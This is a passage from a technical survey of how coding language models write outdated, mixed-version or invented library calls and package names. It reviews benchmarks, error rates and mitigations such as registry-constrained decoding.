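The third change is the most informative because it removes only the apparent contradiction and leaves the code and its proportions unchanged. The prompt should also include the tag in that comparison. If the tags eliminated most of the errors even when old code was far more common, contradiction would be the better explanation. If the errors remained and fell only when the researchers balanced the amounts of old and new code, overshadowing would be the better explanation. In every comparison, the researchers would need to count hybrids separately from outdated answers.

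## How often coding models give outdated, mixed or invented calls

Without such an experiment, the evidence about code comes from tests of existing models. Testers can't determine from these what caused an error, but they can often identify exactly what kind of error it was by looking up which functions exist in the requested version. In the largest of these tests, models rarely wrote a function name from the wrong version. More often, they chose a real function that wasn't the one wanted or wrote a name that has never existed. Material from the wrong version appeared mainly in parameter lists.

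### An index of every function in every version

In that test, LibEvoBench, Cipollone and colleagues asked 13 models about 29 versions of three Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy (for arrays of numbers) and SciPy (for scientific computing). They chose these versions because many public projects still require them.

The researchers built a table for each library, with a row for every public function and a column for every version. They counted a function as present only if it appeared in both the official documentation and an installed copy of that version. Documentation alone wouldn't have been enough, because it can omit functions that exist. PyTorch has included `torch.Size` since its earliest releases, for example, but didn't document it until July 2024. The two sources disagreed in 3.4% of cells, and the researchers left the function's status undecided there. A second table records which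 parameters each function accepts in each version.

| Task | What the model gets | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Completing code | A real program with one call missing | The missing call |
| Naming a function | The module and a description of the function | The function's name |
| Recalling a signature | The function's full name and the library version | All of its parameters |

The programs in the first task come from projects that require one exact version of the library, so the right answer is the call the programmer wrote. The researchers gave the models more help in stages. A model first saw only the code, then also got a description of the missing function with the name removed, and then a comment stating the library version as well. In a final variant, it got the function's name and had to supply the parameters.

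The three tasks contain about 124,000 questions. In the main runs, the models had no tools and couldn't reason before answering. The code-completion instructions also required them to output only the missing code, so they had to answer even if that meant guessing.

Software then used the tables to sort each name as correct, invalid (real but not the one wanted), anachronistic or unknown. The invalid class does not apply to parameters.

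### The gap between stable and evolving APIs

All 13 models did worse, on average, on APIs that had changed. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on stable APIs and 86.1% on changed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% and 82.4%. GPT-4.1 had the widest gap, at 12.6 percentage points.

The size of the gap depends a lot on the task and the library, as GPT-5.5's results show.

| GPT-5.5, stable / evolving | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
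|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code, with a description | 90.4 / 89.0 | 88.0 / 83.6 | 95.4 / 90.1 |
| Naming a function | 92.3 / 84.3 | 92.2 / 87.2 | 89.3 / 87.7 |
| Recalling a signature | 95.7 / 86.1 | 92.5 / 88.4 | 99.0 / 80.1 |

When GPT-5.5 completed PyTorch code, it did about equally well on functions that had changed and functions that had stayed stable. It had much more trouble recalling the exact parameters of changed SciPy functions than those of stable ones. Some older models did better on changed functions when completing NumPy code. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 72.3% on these and 65.9% on stable ones. The two groups contain different functions, so part of the gap, in either direction, could reflect how difficult or common those functions are.

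Scores on stable functions stayed nearly flat from the oldest library release to the newest, while scores on evolving functions fell. For PyTorch, the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points to 24.8 for GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Sonnet 4.6. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern in three more libraries, including Django, which programmers use to build websites.

The programs in the completion task come from public repositories, so the models may have seen some of them in training. This could have raised their scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why they did worse on newer versions.

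### Wrong function names

The next table shows what the models wrote for evolving PyTorch functions when the prompt stated the version. The code-completion rows don't add up to 100%, perhaps because the software couldn't classify every answer.

| Model and task | Correct | Invalid | Anachronistic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, completing code | 90.4% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, naming | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
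| Sonnet 4.6, completing code | 77.1% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, naming | 79.8% | 9.9% | 0.5% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.1, completing code | 67.8% | 15.1% | 0.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.1, naming | 54.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 34.2% |

Hardly any of the wrong names came from another version. For the commercial models, the share was at most 1.2% in any library. This is fairly direct evidence against one form of blending, in which a model fills a gap in code that a programmer wrote for one version with a function from another. GPT-5.5 did this in 0.4% of the PyTorch cases. If programs had 20 such calls each, and each call went wrong independently at that rate, about 8% of the programs would contain at least one such mistake.

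The risk may be higher for functions that maintainers renamed or replaced. Many of the evolving functions kept their names and changed only their parameters, so the model had no older name to use. The low rate also doesn't prove that the models learned what each version contains. According to Cipollone and colleagues, a model that hasn't learned the right function tends to use a common one that exists in most versions. The code may then run but do the wrong thing, or do the task in an older way.

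Unknown names are more common, and their origin is less clear. When asked to name PyTorch functions, most models other than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 invented a name more often than they chose a wrong but real one. GPT-5.1 invented names more than three times as often as it chose wrong real ones. Cipollone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most errors come from confusing real functions and that models seldom make names up, which is true of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

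Some of these unknown names could be hybrids like `client.ChatCompletion.create`. Others are probably guesses that follow the library's naming pattern, such as `client.images.create`, or have nothing to do with versions. The published results don't separate them. One could find the hybrids by searching for unknown names whose parts all occur in the library but never in the same version. Unknown names made up between 0.5% and 6.7% of GPT-5.5's answers, depending on the task and library, so this kind of hybrid would be fairly uncommon even if it accounted for all of them.

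Unknown names have also become rarer. When naming PyTorch functions, GPT-5.1 wrote an unknown name 34.2% of the time, compared with 5.0% for GPT-5.4. More recent training data may explain some of this improvement.

### Parameters from other versions

A function can keep its name while its parameters change. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026), a collection of problems about specific library versions, includes an example from the plotting library Seaborn. The task was to draw a violin plot, which shows how data are distributed, with version 0.13.0. GPT-4o mini chose the right function, `violinplot`, but set the smoothing with `bw`, an old parameter that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` had replaced.

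LibEvoBench shows that errors of this kind are much more common than function names from the wrong version, at least when models list a function's parameters from memory. For functions whose signatures had changed, 6 to 14% of the parameters that most models listed were anachronistic, though the best models' rates were as low as about 4% for some libraries. Roughly another 6 to 42% were unknown. Some of these may be valid, because Python functions can accept parameters that their signatures don't list.

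The figures for PyTorch show how much rarer both errors were when the models wrote calls in real programs.

| Model | Anachronistic, from memory | Unknown, from memory | Anachronistic, in code | Unknown, in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.2% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
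| Qwen3.5 35B | 10.2% | 39.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |

In code, the models' main error was to leave out parameters. A call in a program usually needs only some of a function's parameters, and Cipollone and colleagues suggest that the models also write only the ones they are most confident about.

The anachronistic parameters are the best sign of mixing in this test, but they don't prove it. Suppose the old version of a function accepts `x`, `y` and `bw`, and the new one accepts `x`, `y`, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. If a model asked for the new signature answers with `x`, `y` and `bw`, the answer is outdated, because it reproduces the old signature intact. If it answers with `x`, `y`, `bw` and `bw_method`, the answer is a hybrid that fits neither version. Both answers contain exactly one anachronistic parameter, so counting these parameters can't distinguish the two cases. Cipollone and colleagues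 have the complete signature for every version, so they could check whether all the parameters in an answer ever occurred together. Until someone does this, the rates measure only how often old or future parameters appear, not how often models blend two signatures.

### Mixing across several lines

Each LibEvoBench task tests a single call, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model mixes versions within a program it writes. Liu and colleagues come closer. They collected 3,120 programs written by five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and had experienced programmers check them by hand for hallucinations. The programmers found 1,212 faulty passages. Three of these (0.25%) fell under "Inconsistent Libraries", the category for code that mixes library versions or similar libraries, and all three programs failed their tests.

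The number of programs that mixed versions may be even lower, since the class also includes programs that mix two libraries. But the tasks gave the models few opportunities to mix versions or libraries. About a quarter of the programs were for HumanEval, whose short exercises need only Python's built-in functions and standard libraries. The rest were functions from real Python and Java projects, and the study doesn't report how many of these involved a library with incompatible versions.

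Hybrids within a single call would probably count as mistakes about a library or the project itself, which made up 26% of the faulty passages. That class also includes mistakes about project-specific functions that the prompt didn't describe and a model could hardly have known. So the study suggests that hybrids spread over several lines are rare, but it doesn't show how often hybrid calls occur.

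*GitChameleon 2.0* treats one answer as outdated that seems to be a hybrid. The task was to change how Flask, a tool for building web applications, converts data to JSON, a common text format. The problem specified Flask 3.0.0, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set `app.json.encoder`. Misra and colleagues describe this as an old property that Flask has removed, but the old property was `app.json_encoder`, with an underscore. The `app.json` object belongs to the newer design. The model therefore seems to have combined the new object with part of the old name, much like `client.ChatCompletion`. One example can't show how common this is, but it suggests that studies may count some hybrids as outdated answers.

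### Whether models follow the version they are given

In LibEvoBench, naming the library version made almost no difference to how well models completed code, though it should change their answers if they keep versions apart. Adding a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but then adding the version number brought no measurable gain. The researchers had removed any mention of versions from the descriptions, so the first gain came from the information about what the function should do.

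Cipollone and colleagues conclude that current models are largely "version-oblivious". That may be too strong. The models rarely used a function from the wrong version, so the version number could prevent few errors, and the surrounding code may already have shown which version the program needed. Still, a model that had learned what each version contains could have used the number to replace a familiar older function with the newer one, and the models seldom did this.

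The version number helped slightly more when the researchers let three models reason before answering. It raised accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions by 2.5 points for GPT-5.1, 2.8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7 for Sonnet 4.6. Without reasoning, the changes were 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 points. Reasoning generally improved scores, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened towards recent releases, from 5.2 to 21.7 points for GPT-5.1.

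The surrounding code seems to influence models more than a version number does. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* tested seven models on 145 deprecated functions and their replacements, from eight Python libraries. About a third of its 28,125 prompts came from code that used the deprecated function, and the rest from code that used the replacement. The models wrote deprecated calls much more often when the surrounding code was outdated, as expected if they infer the version from context.

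However, the two groups of prompts may also cover different functions. If programmers still use one function's deprecated form but have abandoned another's, the first function will appear more often in the old code. A model that ignored the context and always wrote the more common form of each function would then also seem to follow the version used in the surrounding code. Comparing old and current code for the same function would avoid this problem.

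The mismatches matter most for blending, since a deprecated call in current code could make the program a hybrid. It won't always do so, because the surrounding code may not depend on the version, and a deprecated function often still works alongside its replacement.

Models are more likely to use an obsolete library when the question names it. Lin, Liu and Bao, in *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?* (2026), gave five models 667 Stack Overflow questions whose accepted answers used one of 20 obsolete libraries. Every prompt asked for code that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date". Among answers that used either the old library or a known replacement, 82 to 87% used a replacement when the question described only the task, compared with 48 to 66% when it named the old library.

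Someone who asks about a library by name may want an answer that uses it, so these results don't necessarily show a failure to use current libraries. Some of the old libraries also still work. Models replaced `pytz`, a library for time zones, in at most 13% of cases, although Python now has a built-in alternative. They replaced libraries that had long been unmaintained in 86 to 96% of cases. The study doesn't show whether any answers mixed the old library with the new one.

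Lin and colleagues also found that the models made much better choices when the prompt stated that a library was deprecated or suggested a modern alternative. A version number, by contrast, helps only if the model has already learned what changed in that version.

### Tests that run the code

Looking up names can't show whether a program works, and early tests of version-specific code had a similar limitation. VersiCode, a 2024 dataset, mostly compared the text of a model's code with a reference answer. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) credit VersiCode with showing that models do worse when the requested version isn't the dominant one in their training data.

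Misra and colleagues instead run each program with the library version named in the prompt. Their 328 problems concern documented changes in 26 Python libraries. For example, one problem requires a statistical function in a program that uses PyTorch 1.9.0. PyTorch didn't include that function until version 1.11, so a correct program has to use SciPy. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so the models' training data should include at least some text about them.

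Without tools, most of the larger commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 55.2%. Some of the failures may be due to faulty reasoning rather than use of the wrong version, and the collection has no matching problems about unchanged functions for comparison. The most common failures were assertion errors, in which a program fails one of the test's checks, and type errors, which can result from passing a parameter that a function doesn't accept. An outdated parameter can also cause an assertion error. For example, the test for the Seaborn problem explicitly rejected `bw`.

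Models did much better when they could see a test result and revise their code. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 63.4%, and that of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. An error message can show that a function or parameter doesn't exist even if the model has learned nothing about the version.

Retrieving documentation helped less. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with retrieval, 59.4%, though the search found only about half of the relevant documents. Even with the right page, a model may still rely on what it learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examines this conflict in code generation.

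Web search sometimes lowered scores. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems on its own. As an agent that could search the web but not run code, it solved only 24 to 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using one search engine, solved 41.7% when it couldn't run code and 55.3% when it could. These are old models, and newer ones may use search results better.

A model may also not use the tools it has. Cipollone and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch questions that each stated the library version, and it never searched. They argue that a model looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. A familiar function that still exists in the requested version doesn't signal such a gap.

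More recent agents still have trouble with library changes, at least in whole projects. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, August 2026) describes DEPBENCH, a test in which agents have to upgrade the libraries a project uses and repair whatever breaks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 104 of 203 tasks. An agent can fail a task without writing any outdated or hybrid calls, for example by overlooking a part of the project that needs repair.

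GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. Later models may well do better, since invented names became much rarer between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

### Too little new text or too much old text

Models do worse on recent versions partly because some came out after the knowledge cutoff, but that does not explain the whole decline. If models did badly on these versions only because they had seen too little text about them, contradictory training data would not be the main problem. Cipollone and colleagues compared release dates with the cutoffs that developers have published. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 have a cutoff of August 2025 and GPT-5.5 one of December 2025, all later than every version in the test, yet their scores on evolving functions still fell towards the newest releases. For models whose cutoff fell within the period tested, scores dropped by 4.8 points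 across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

The researchers attribute the rest to how much code for each version existed by the time of training. They rule out closeness to the cutoff as the cause because scores on stable functions didn't fall. This comparison can rule out some causes, such as newer programs being harder. But it's a weak control for scarce text, because stable functions work the same way in every version, so the models could still use what they had learned from older code.

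The effects of scarce and conflicting training data are also hard to separate here, because the newest versions have both problems. Knowledge overshadowing, which depends on the ratio of old text to new, would produce the same decline.

For the oldest releases, Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.6 points lower on evolving PyTorch functions than on stable ones, even though code for these releases has had the longest time to accumulate. This gap could reflect conflict with later text, but it could also exist because the evolving functions are less common or harder to use.

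Comparing different kinds of change is more promising. A completely new function has no earlier version to conflict with, although there may be an older way to do the same task. If models do as badly on new functions as on changed ones, scarce training data may be enough to explain the errors. The results in *GitChameleon 2.0* favour this explanation, because new features were the hardest category. Without a chance to revise their code, models solved 25 to 50% of these problems, compared with 55 to 65% of those in which an existing function's behaviour had changed.

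*RustEvo²* found the opposite for Rust, a programming language with a new release about every six weeks. Liang and colleagues turned 588 changes to Rust and its libraries into programming tasks and tested ten models on them.

| Kind of change in Rust | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Function newly declared stable | 65.8% |
| Parameters or return type changed | 58.2% |
| Function deprecated | 40.4% |
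| Behaviour changed, but not the name or parameters | 38.0% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In this part of the Rust test, the prompt included information about the function, so models depended less on what they had learned about it in training. Rust's developers also often release a function in experimental form before declaring it stable, so a newly stable function may already have appeared in the training data. Even with the information in the prompt, models had the most trouble with functions that looked the same as before but behaved differently. Older knowledge may have conflicted with the new behavior, or such changes may simply be harder to handle. The figure for deprecated functions is less reliable because it comes from only about 24 tasks.

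Liang and colleagues also compared 50 tasks about evolving functions with 50 about stable ones. The models averaged 54.6% on the evolving functions and 72.2% on the stable ones, again with information about the function in the prompt. As in LibEvoBench, the two groups contained different functions.

Their comparison covered changes made before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Without information about the function, five models solved 56.1% of the earlier tasks and 32.5% of the later ones. Missing knowledge alone does not explain this difference of 23.6 points, because it grew to 29.5 points when the prompt supplied the information, with 70.9% of the earlier tasks solved and 41.4% of the later ones. Either the later tasks were harder, or models make poor use of information about functions they have never seen.

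A scarcity of new code can also look like a preference for old code, as an example from Liang and colleagues shows. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that would be simplest with `first_chunk_mut`, a function that returns the beginning of a list. The model wrote a longer, less safe version in an older style, though it used the new function when the prompt mentioned it. They attribute the older style partly to patterns that were more frequent in the training data. But the function became stable in March 2024 and the model's cutoff was in April 2024, so the training data can't have contained much code that used it.

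## Invented package names

Tests of library functions have shown that models sometimes write names that never existed, but it is hard to tell where those names come from. Package names are easier to study. A package is a published library that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, so researchers can check the registry to see whether a name exists. Packages also usually keep the same name across versions, so a wrong name seldom comes from another version. Invented names are also a security risk, because attackers can publish malicious software under them.

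### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so they also prompted each model to list the packages needed, once for the code it had written and once for the original task. They checked the names against lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

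Many of these invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Restricting the models to their most likely tokens didn't lower the overall rate of invented names.

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). Depending on the model, between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package mentions were invented. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.8%. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found an average rate of 29.7% for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

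The rates from 2024 and 2026 are only roughly comparable. Churilov took names from the install commands and import lines in the code rather than asking the models to list packages. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

Spracklen and colleagues found that all the models invented more Python packages when prompted about topics popular in 2023 than about older ones. They attribute this partly to the models' knowledge cutoffs. But the five newer models showed the same pattern, although their training data should include plenty of text from 2023. Their invention rate was 3.1% on Stack Overflow questions from 2023 and 2.3% on older ones. The more recent topics may simply be rarer in the training data, or harder.

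### Real names that look invented

Registries change, so the date of the check matters. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two separate sources lacked it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. For names that did exist, he compared the package's creation date with when the model wrote the name. Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models wrote them, someone had registered 25 by November 2026, and a simple lookup would have counted those as real. The opposite error, counting a real package as invented, was more common. The 2025 package lists Churilov had previously used were missing 161 packages that already existed when the models named them.

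A Python package can also be installed under one name and imported under another. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Protocol Buffers, a data format. The line `import google.protobuf` is correct, but `pip install google-protobuf` is not, because the package is called `protobuf`. Churilov at first treated the import names of real packages as package names, so his list of names that all five models invented included 26 that came only from correct import lines. After this and other corrections, the list has 104 names, and each model's rate is about a fifth lower.

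These mistakes were concentrated among the names that the models agreed on. Import names made up only 54 of the 2,299 Python names (2%) that Churilov first suspected, but 26 of the 121 (21%) that all five models wrote. Models are more likely to agree on a correct name than on a wrong one, so wide agreement on an "invented" symbol is a reason to recheck the list of real symbols. The same applies to functions and parameters, which can be missing from an index because the index is incomplete.

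Other studies have had similar problems. Python's standard library comes with the language, so modules such as `os` aren't on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting these modules as invented packages would have raised their Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% with ordinary sampling, and by up to 9.4 percentage points with other methods.

Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, report that 22% of references to crates, Rust's packages, were inventions. By their own analysis, 45% of these were real modules inside a crate. The ten most frequent inventions also include `trefcell`, `tu32` and `ttcplistener`, which look like Rust's own types `RefCell`, `u32` and `TcpListener` with a stray "t" in front, perhaps left over from a tab character. The rate barely changed with model size or the randomness of the output, as one would expect if many of the supposed inventions were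 counting errors. They also report that 86% of the remaining inventions were within five edits of a real crate name, but their examples include `tokentree` and `servicebuilder`, which are probably types as well.

### What the names resemble

The 104 names that all five models invented account for 42% of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data. He sorted the 104 names by their resemblance to real names.

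| Category | Names | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| One edit away from a registered package | 54 | 1,571 |
| Under an npm prefix that belongs to an organisation | 4 | 148 |
| Other | 46 | 980 |

An edit adds, removes or changes one character. A match at one edit is weak evidence that the model misspelled that package's name, because with about 857,000 names on PyPI and about 4.2 million on npm, some matches will be coincidences. At two edits, 81 of the 104 names would match something. The four names under an organisation's prefix belong to Ember, a web framework. Programs do import modules with these names, but Ember ships them inside its main package, so nobody can install them separately.

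Spracklen and colleagues measured the same distance for 76,489 invented Python names. Only 13.4% were one or two edits from a real package, and 48.6% were at least six away, so most were not near-copies of a real name. But this measure can easily miss a name that joins parts of two real ones.

Eriksen describes one such name in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. In January 2026, he found that 237 public code repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that nobody had ever published. He traced the name to a set of 47 instruction files that a model had written. The name looks like a combination of `jscodeshift`, a tool for making automatic changes to code, and `react-codemod`, a collection of such changes for the React framework. It is six single-character edits from `jscodeshift` and five from `react-codemod`.

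`react-codeshift` is the clearest example of blending among package names, although Eriksen infers from the name alone that it combines *react-codemod* and jscodeshift. It doesn't involve a contradiction, because npm's *react-codemod* page describes the collection as scripts for use with jscodeshift, so correct and current text would mention the two together. A later model could learn the invented name from the repositories that contain it. The name also now exists on npm, because Eriksen registered it to keep attackers from doing so.

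Other names seem to extend a pattern. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http` and the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` in the same program. In both names, the kind of data comes before its destination. As with `client.images.create()`, a model could arrive at the wrong name by generalising from correct ones.

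### Whether old or contradictory text could be the source

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with data from a European weather centre. Its answer included real packages, but also `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which are not on PyPI. `ecmwfr` is a real package for R, another programming language, and `pyeawr` has no obvious source.

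| Kind of invented name | Example | Could old or contradictory text explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two real names joined | `react-codeshift` | Possibly, but correct and compatible text is enough |
| Name from another ecosystem | `ecmwfr` | Not needed, because text about each language can be correct |
| Removed package | A package that npm took down as malware | Yes, if the model learned the name before the removal |
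| No visible source | `pyeawr` | Unknown |

There is no count of joined names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the invented Python names were real npm packages, and under 1% were real packages in eight other registries. The 8.7% may overstate how often models confuse languages. At the time, npm had about nine times as many packages as PyPI, so a plausible name could exist there by chance.

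Removed packages are the most direct test of outdated data. Spracklen and colleagues listed 12,871 packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 but had since disappeared from PyPI. Of the invented names, 133 (0.17%) were on the list, far fewer than they had expected. Churilov found 23 invented names that had once been used for malware packages and 15 more whose npm packages had been unpublished. Some of these may still be guesses rather than names recalled from old data, because attackers choose plausible-sounding names.

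Abandoned packages usually stay in the registry, so they count as real. If a model recommends one, none of these studies would detect that the answer is outdated. Outdated text therefore seems to explain very few invented names, though it may explain many poor choices among real ones.

Contradictory text is harder to rule out. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family and presumably shared training data. If the models had mostly copied wrong names from that data, related models should have agreed more often. The 104 shared names are more likely to have a common source. Churilov suggests that tutorials may refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, or that the models may overextend the same naming conventions. Searching an open training set for the 104 names would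 help decide between these explanations.

### A poorly learned boundary

Training text contains many real package names but rarely includes information about which names don't exist, so a model has to infer the difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues treat invented packages as a failure to learn this difference well. On this view, a model can invent packages without having seen contradictory text, just as it can make errors about facts that appear only once in its training data.

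Models seem to have partly learned which package names are real. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether packages were valid, three of them recognised their own inventions more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. Models are less reliable when the user supplies the name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models complied with a request to use an npm package that doesn't exist, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made up configuration options for it.

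Liu, Zhao and colleagues developed a method called BOUND to help models distinguish real package names from invented ones. It finds the five weight matrices that most affect a model's preference for invented names over real ones, and adds a small set of trainable weights to each. It then trains the added weights on 50 prompts to make real names more likely and invented ones less likely, while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

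BOUND tested three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that had often led to invented packages. On prompts that weren't used in training, the share of invented packages fell from 44% to 15%. Training on fifty prompts can't teach a model which packages are on PyPI, so the models probably learned to make better use of what they already knew, or to prefer safer names. But when the models wrote complete programs, the share fell only from 26% to 23%, so the training may have taught them mainly how to answer requests for a list of packages.

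Other kinds of training also help. Spracklen and colleagues further trained DeepSeek Coder on answers from which they had removed the invented names. This cut the model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) repeatedly searches for new prompts that lead to inventions and trains only against the offending tokens. It reports 88% fewer inventions with no loss on coding tests. Developers can therefore reduce inventions without sorting old text from new, but these results don't show what caused the inventions.

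### Checking names as the model writes

A registry can also prevent invented names without any training. PackMonitor detects when a model starts to write a package name in an install command, then blocks every token that couldn't lead to one of the 706,618 names on its PyPI list. The name can end only when it matches one of them. Install commands therefore can't contain invented names, and the measured rate was zero for all five models tested, compared with 3 to 8% without the check. Scores on a standard coding test didn't change, but answers took 7 to 28% longer.

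The check ensures that a package exists, but not that it is the right one. For example, once a model has written `google-`, it can no longer produce `protobuf` and has to complete another real package name. Djire and colleagues tried to measure usefulness by comparing recommendations with the packages whose descriptions best matched the task. Only about 13 to 15% of the recommended packages were among the top one to ten matches, though a package can be useful even if its description doesn't closely match the task.

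They also tried putting five relevant package names from the registry into the prompt, though the model could still ignore them. This lowered the average rate of invented names from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript the rate rose for seven of the eight models, possibly because the npm search worked badly. Neither method deals with abandoned packages.

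## What happens when the model is shown current documentation

A registry lists which packages exist but not how to call them. A programmer can supply that information by putting the library's current documentation into the prompt. This can correct what the model learned in training, but it also creates a context-memory conflict between the documentation and that earlier learning, where the model can again mix versions.

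Suppose a model finished training before OpenAI's rewrite, and a user pastes in the documentation for version 1. The model might copy `client = OpenAI()` from the documentation and then write `client.ChatCompletion.create(...)`, using the name it learned in training. The result would be a hybrid even though all of the model's training data described the same version, so making the training data more consistent would not prevent hybrids of this kind.

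### Results with and without documentation

In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues tested this situation with 270 changes to eight Python libraries. The changes appeared in versions released after December 2023, and the training data of the 11 models they tested ended before then. The models are old by now. Seven came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four, all from the DeepSeek-R1 family, came out in 2025.

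In each prompt, the researchers asked for a short program demonstrating the updated function. In one condition, the prompt included only a description of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. In the other, it also included the function's documentation. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each program used the new API at least in part, and its classifications matched people's in 91.4% of 1,000 cases. They then ran the programs classified as using the new API with the library version that introduced the change.

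With only a description, 74.64% of the programs used the new API, and 42.55% of those ran. Documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. When the models also reasoned about the documentation first and then checked their own code against it, the share that ran rose to about 74%. Most of that gain came from the checking.

These shares of running programs exclude programs that ignored the new API. The published counts imply that when the models were given only a description, 34% of all programs used the new API and ran. This rose to 58% with documentation and 67% when the models also checked their code.

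Including documentation in the prompt sometimes lowered the share of programs that ran. For functions that had been changed but not removed, GPT-4o mini's share fell from 77.7% to 70.2%. CodeLlama-13B's share fell from 41.9% to 14.3%, then rose to 64.2% when the model checked its code.

### Why changed parameters are harder than replaced functions

The next table gives the averages for the three kinds of change. The last two columns cover only programs that used the new API.

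| Kind of change | Used the new API, with documentation | Ran, with documentation | Ran, with documentation and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function replaced by another | 94.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| Existing function changed | 87.1% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| New function added | 96.7% | 63.7% | 74.8% |

The models handled replaced functions most easily, partly because the replacement was often an older function they had already learned. A changed function usually differs from the old version by only a parameter or two. Ashik and colleagues suggest that these small changes conflict more strongly with what a model has learned, so the model keeps using the old parameters.

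Too much reliance on nearby text could also contribute. The old parameters are no longer likely to follow when the function has a new name, but if the name is unchanged, only the documentation further up in the prompt favours the new parameters. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The researchers' scoring may exaggerate the difference. A program can often call a changed function correctly without using the changed parameter, but this could count as ignoring the update. In 43.4% of the failures to adopt a changed function, the program called the right function but ignored the changes to its parameters.

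### How many answers mixed old and new

Even with documentation and self-checking, 195 of the 2,970 programs didn't adopt the update, according to the model that judged them. Ashik and colleagues used a language model to sort these failures too.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 195 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the update | 42.1% | 82 |
| Used only the old API | 16.4% | 32 |
| Mixed old and new | 12.3% | 24 |
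| Invented, irrelevant or other code | 29.2% | 57 |

The 24 mixed answers make up 0.8% of all the programs. Judging by the breakdown by kind of change, about 22 of them involved changed functions. Those functions changed after the models' training data ended, so the training data probably contained only the old form. If these answers are hybrids, the likely cause is a conflict between the prompt and the weights rather than contradictory training data.

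Some answers are hard to classify. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new function `unique_values`, GPT-4o mini wrote `unique_values = np.unique(array)`, which calls an older function and uses the new function's name for a variable. The researchers count this as ignoring the update. It isn't a hybrid of incompatible approaches, because the older function still works.

There could be many more hybrids than 24. A program that used even part of the new API was supposed to count as adopting it, so most hybrids should be among the other 2,775 programs. Of these, 781 failed to run, about 208 of them because of wrong parameters. Some of those 208 may have passed an old parameter to an updated function. If all of them were hybrids, which is unlikely, the total would be about 8% of all programs. Neither count would include hybrids that ran.

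The 24 may also include harmless answers, such as a program that shows the old call next to the new one for comparison. The researchers checked only 20 of the 195 classifications by hand.

### Which parts of the documentation help

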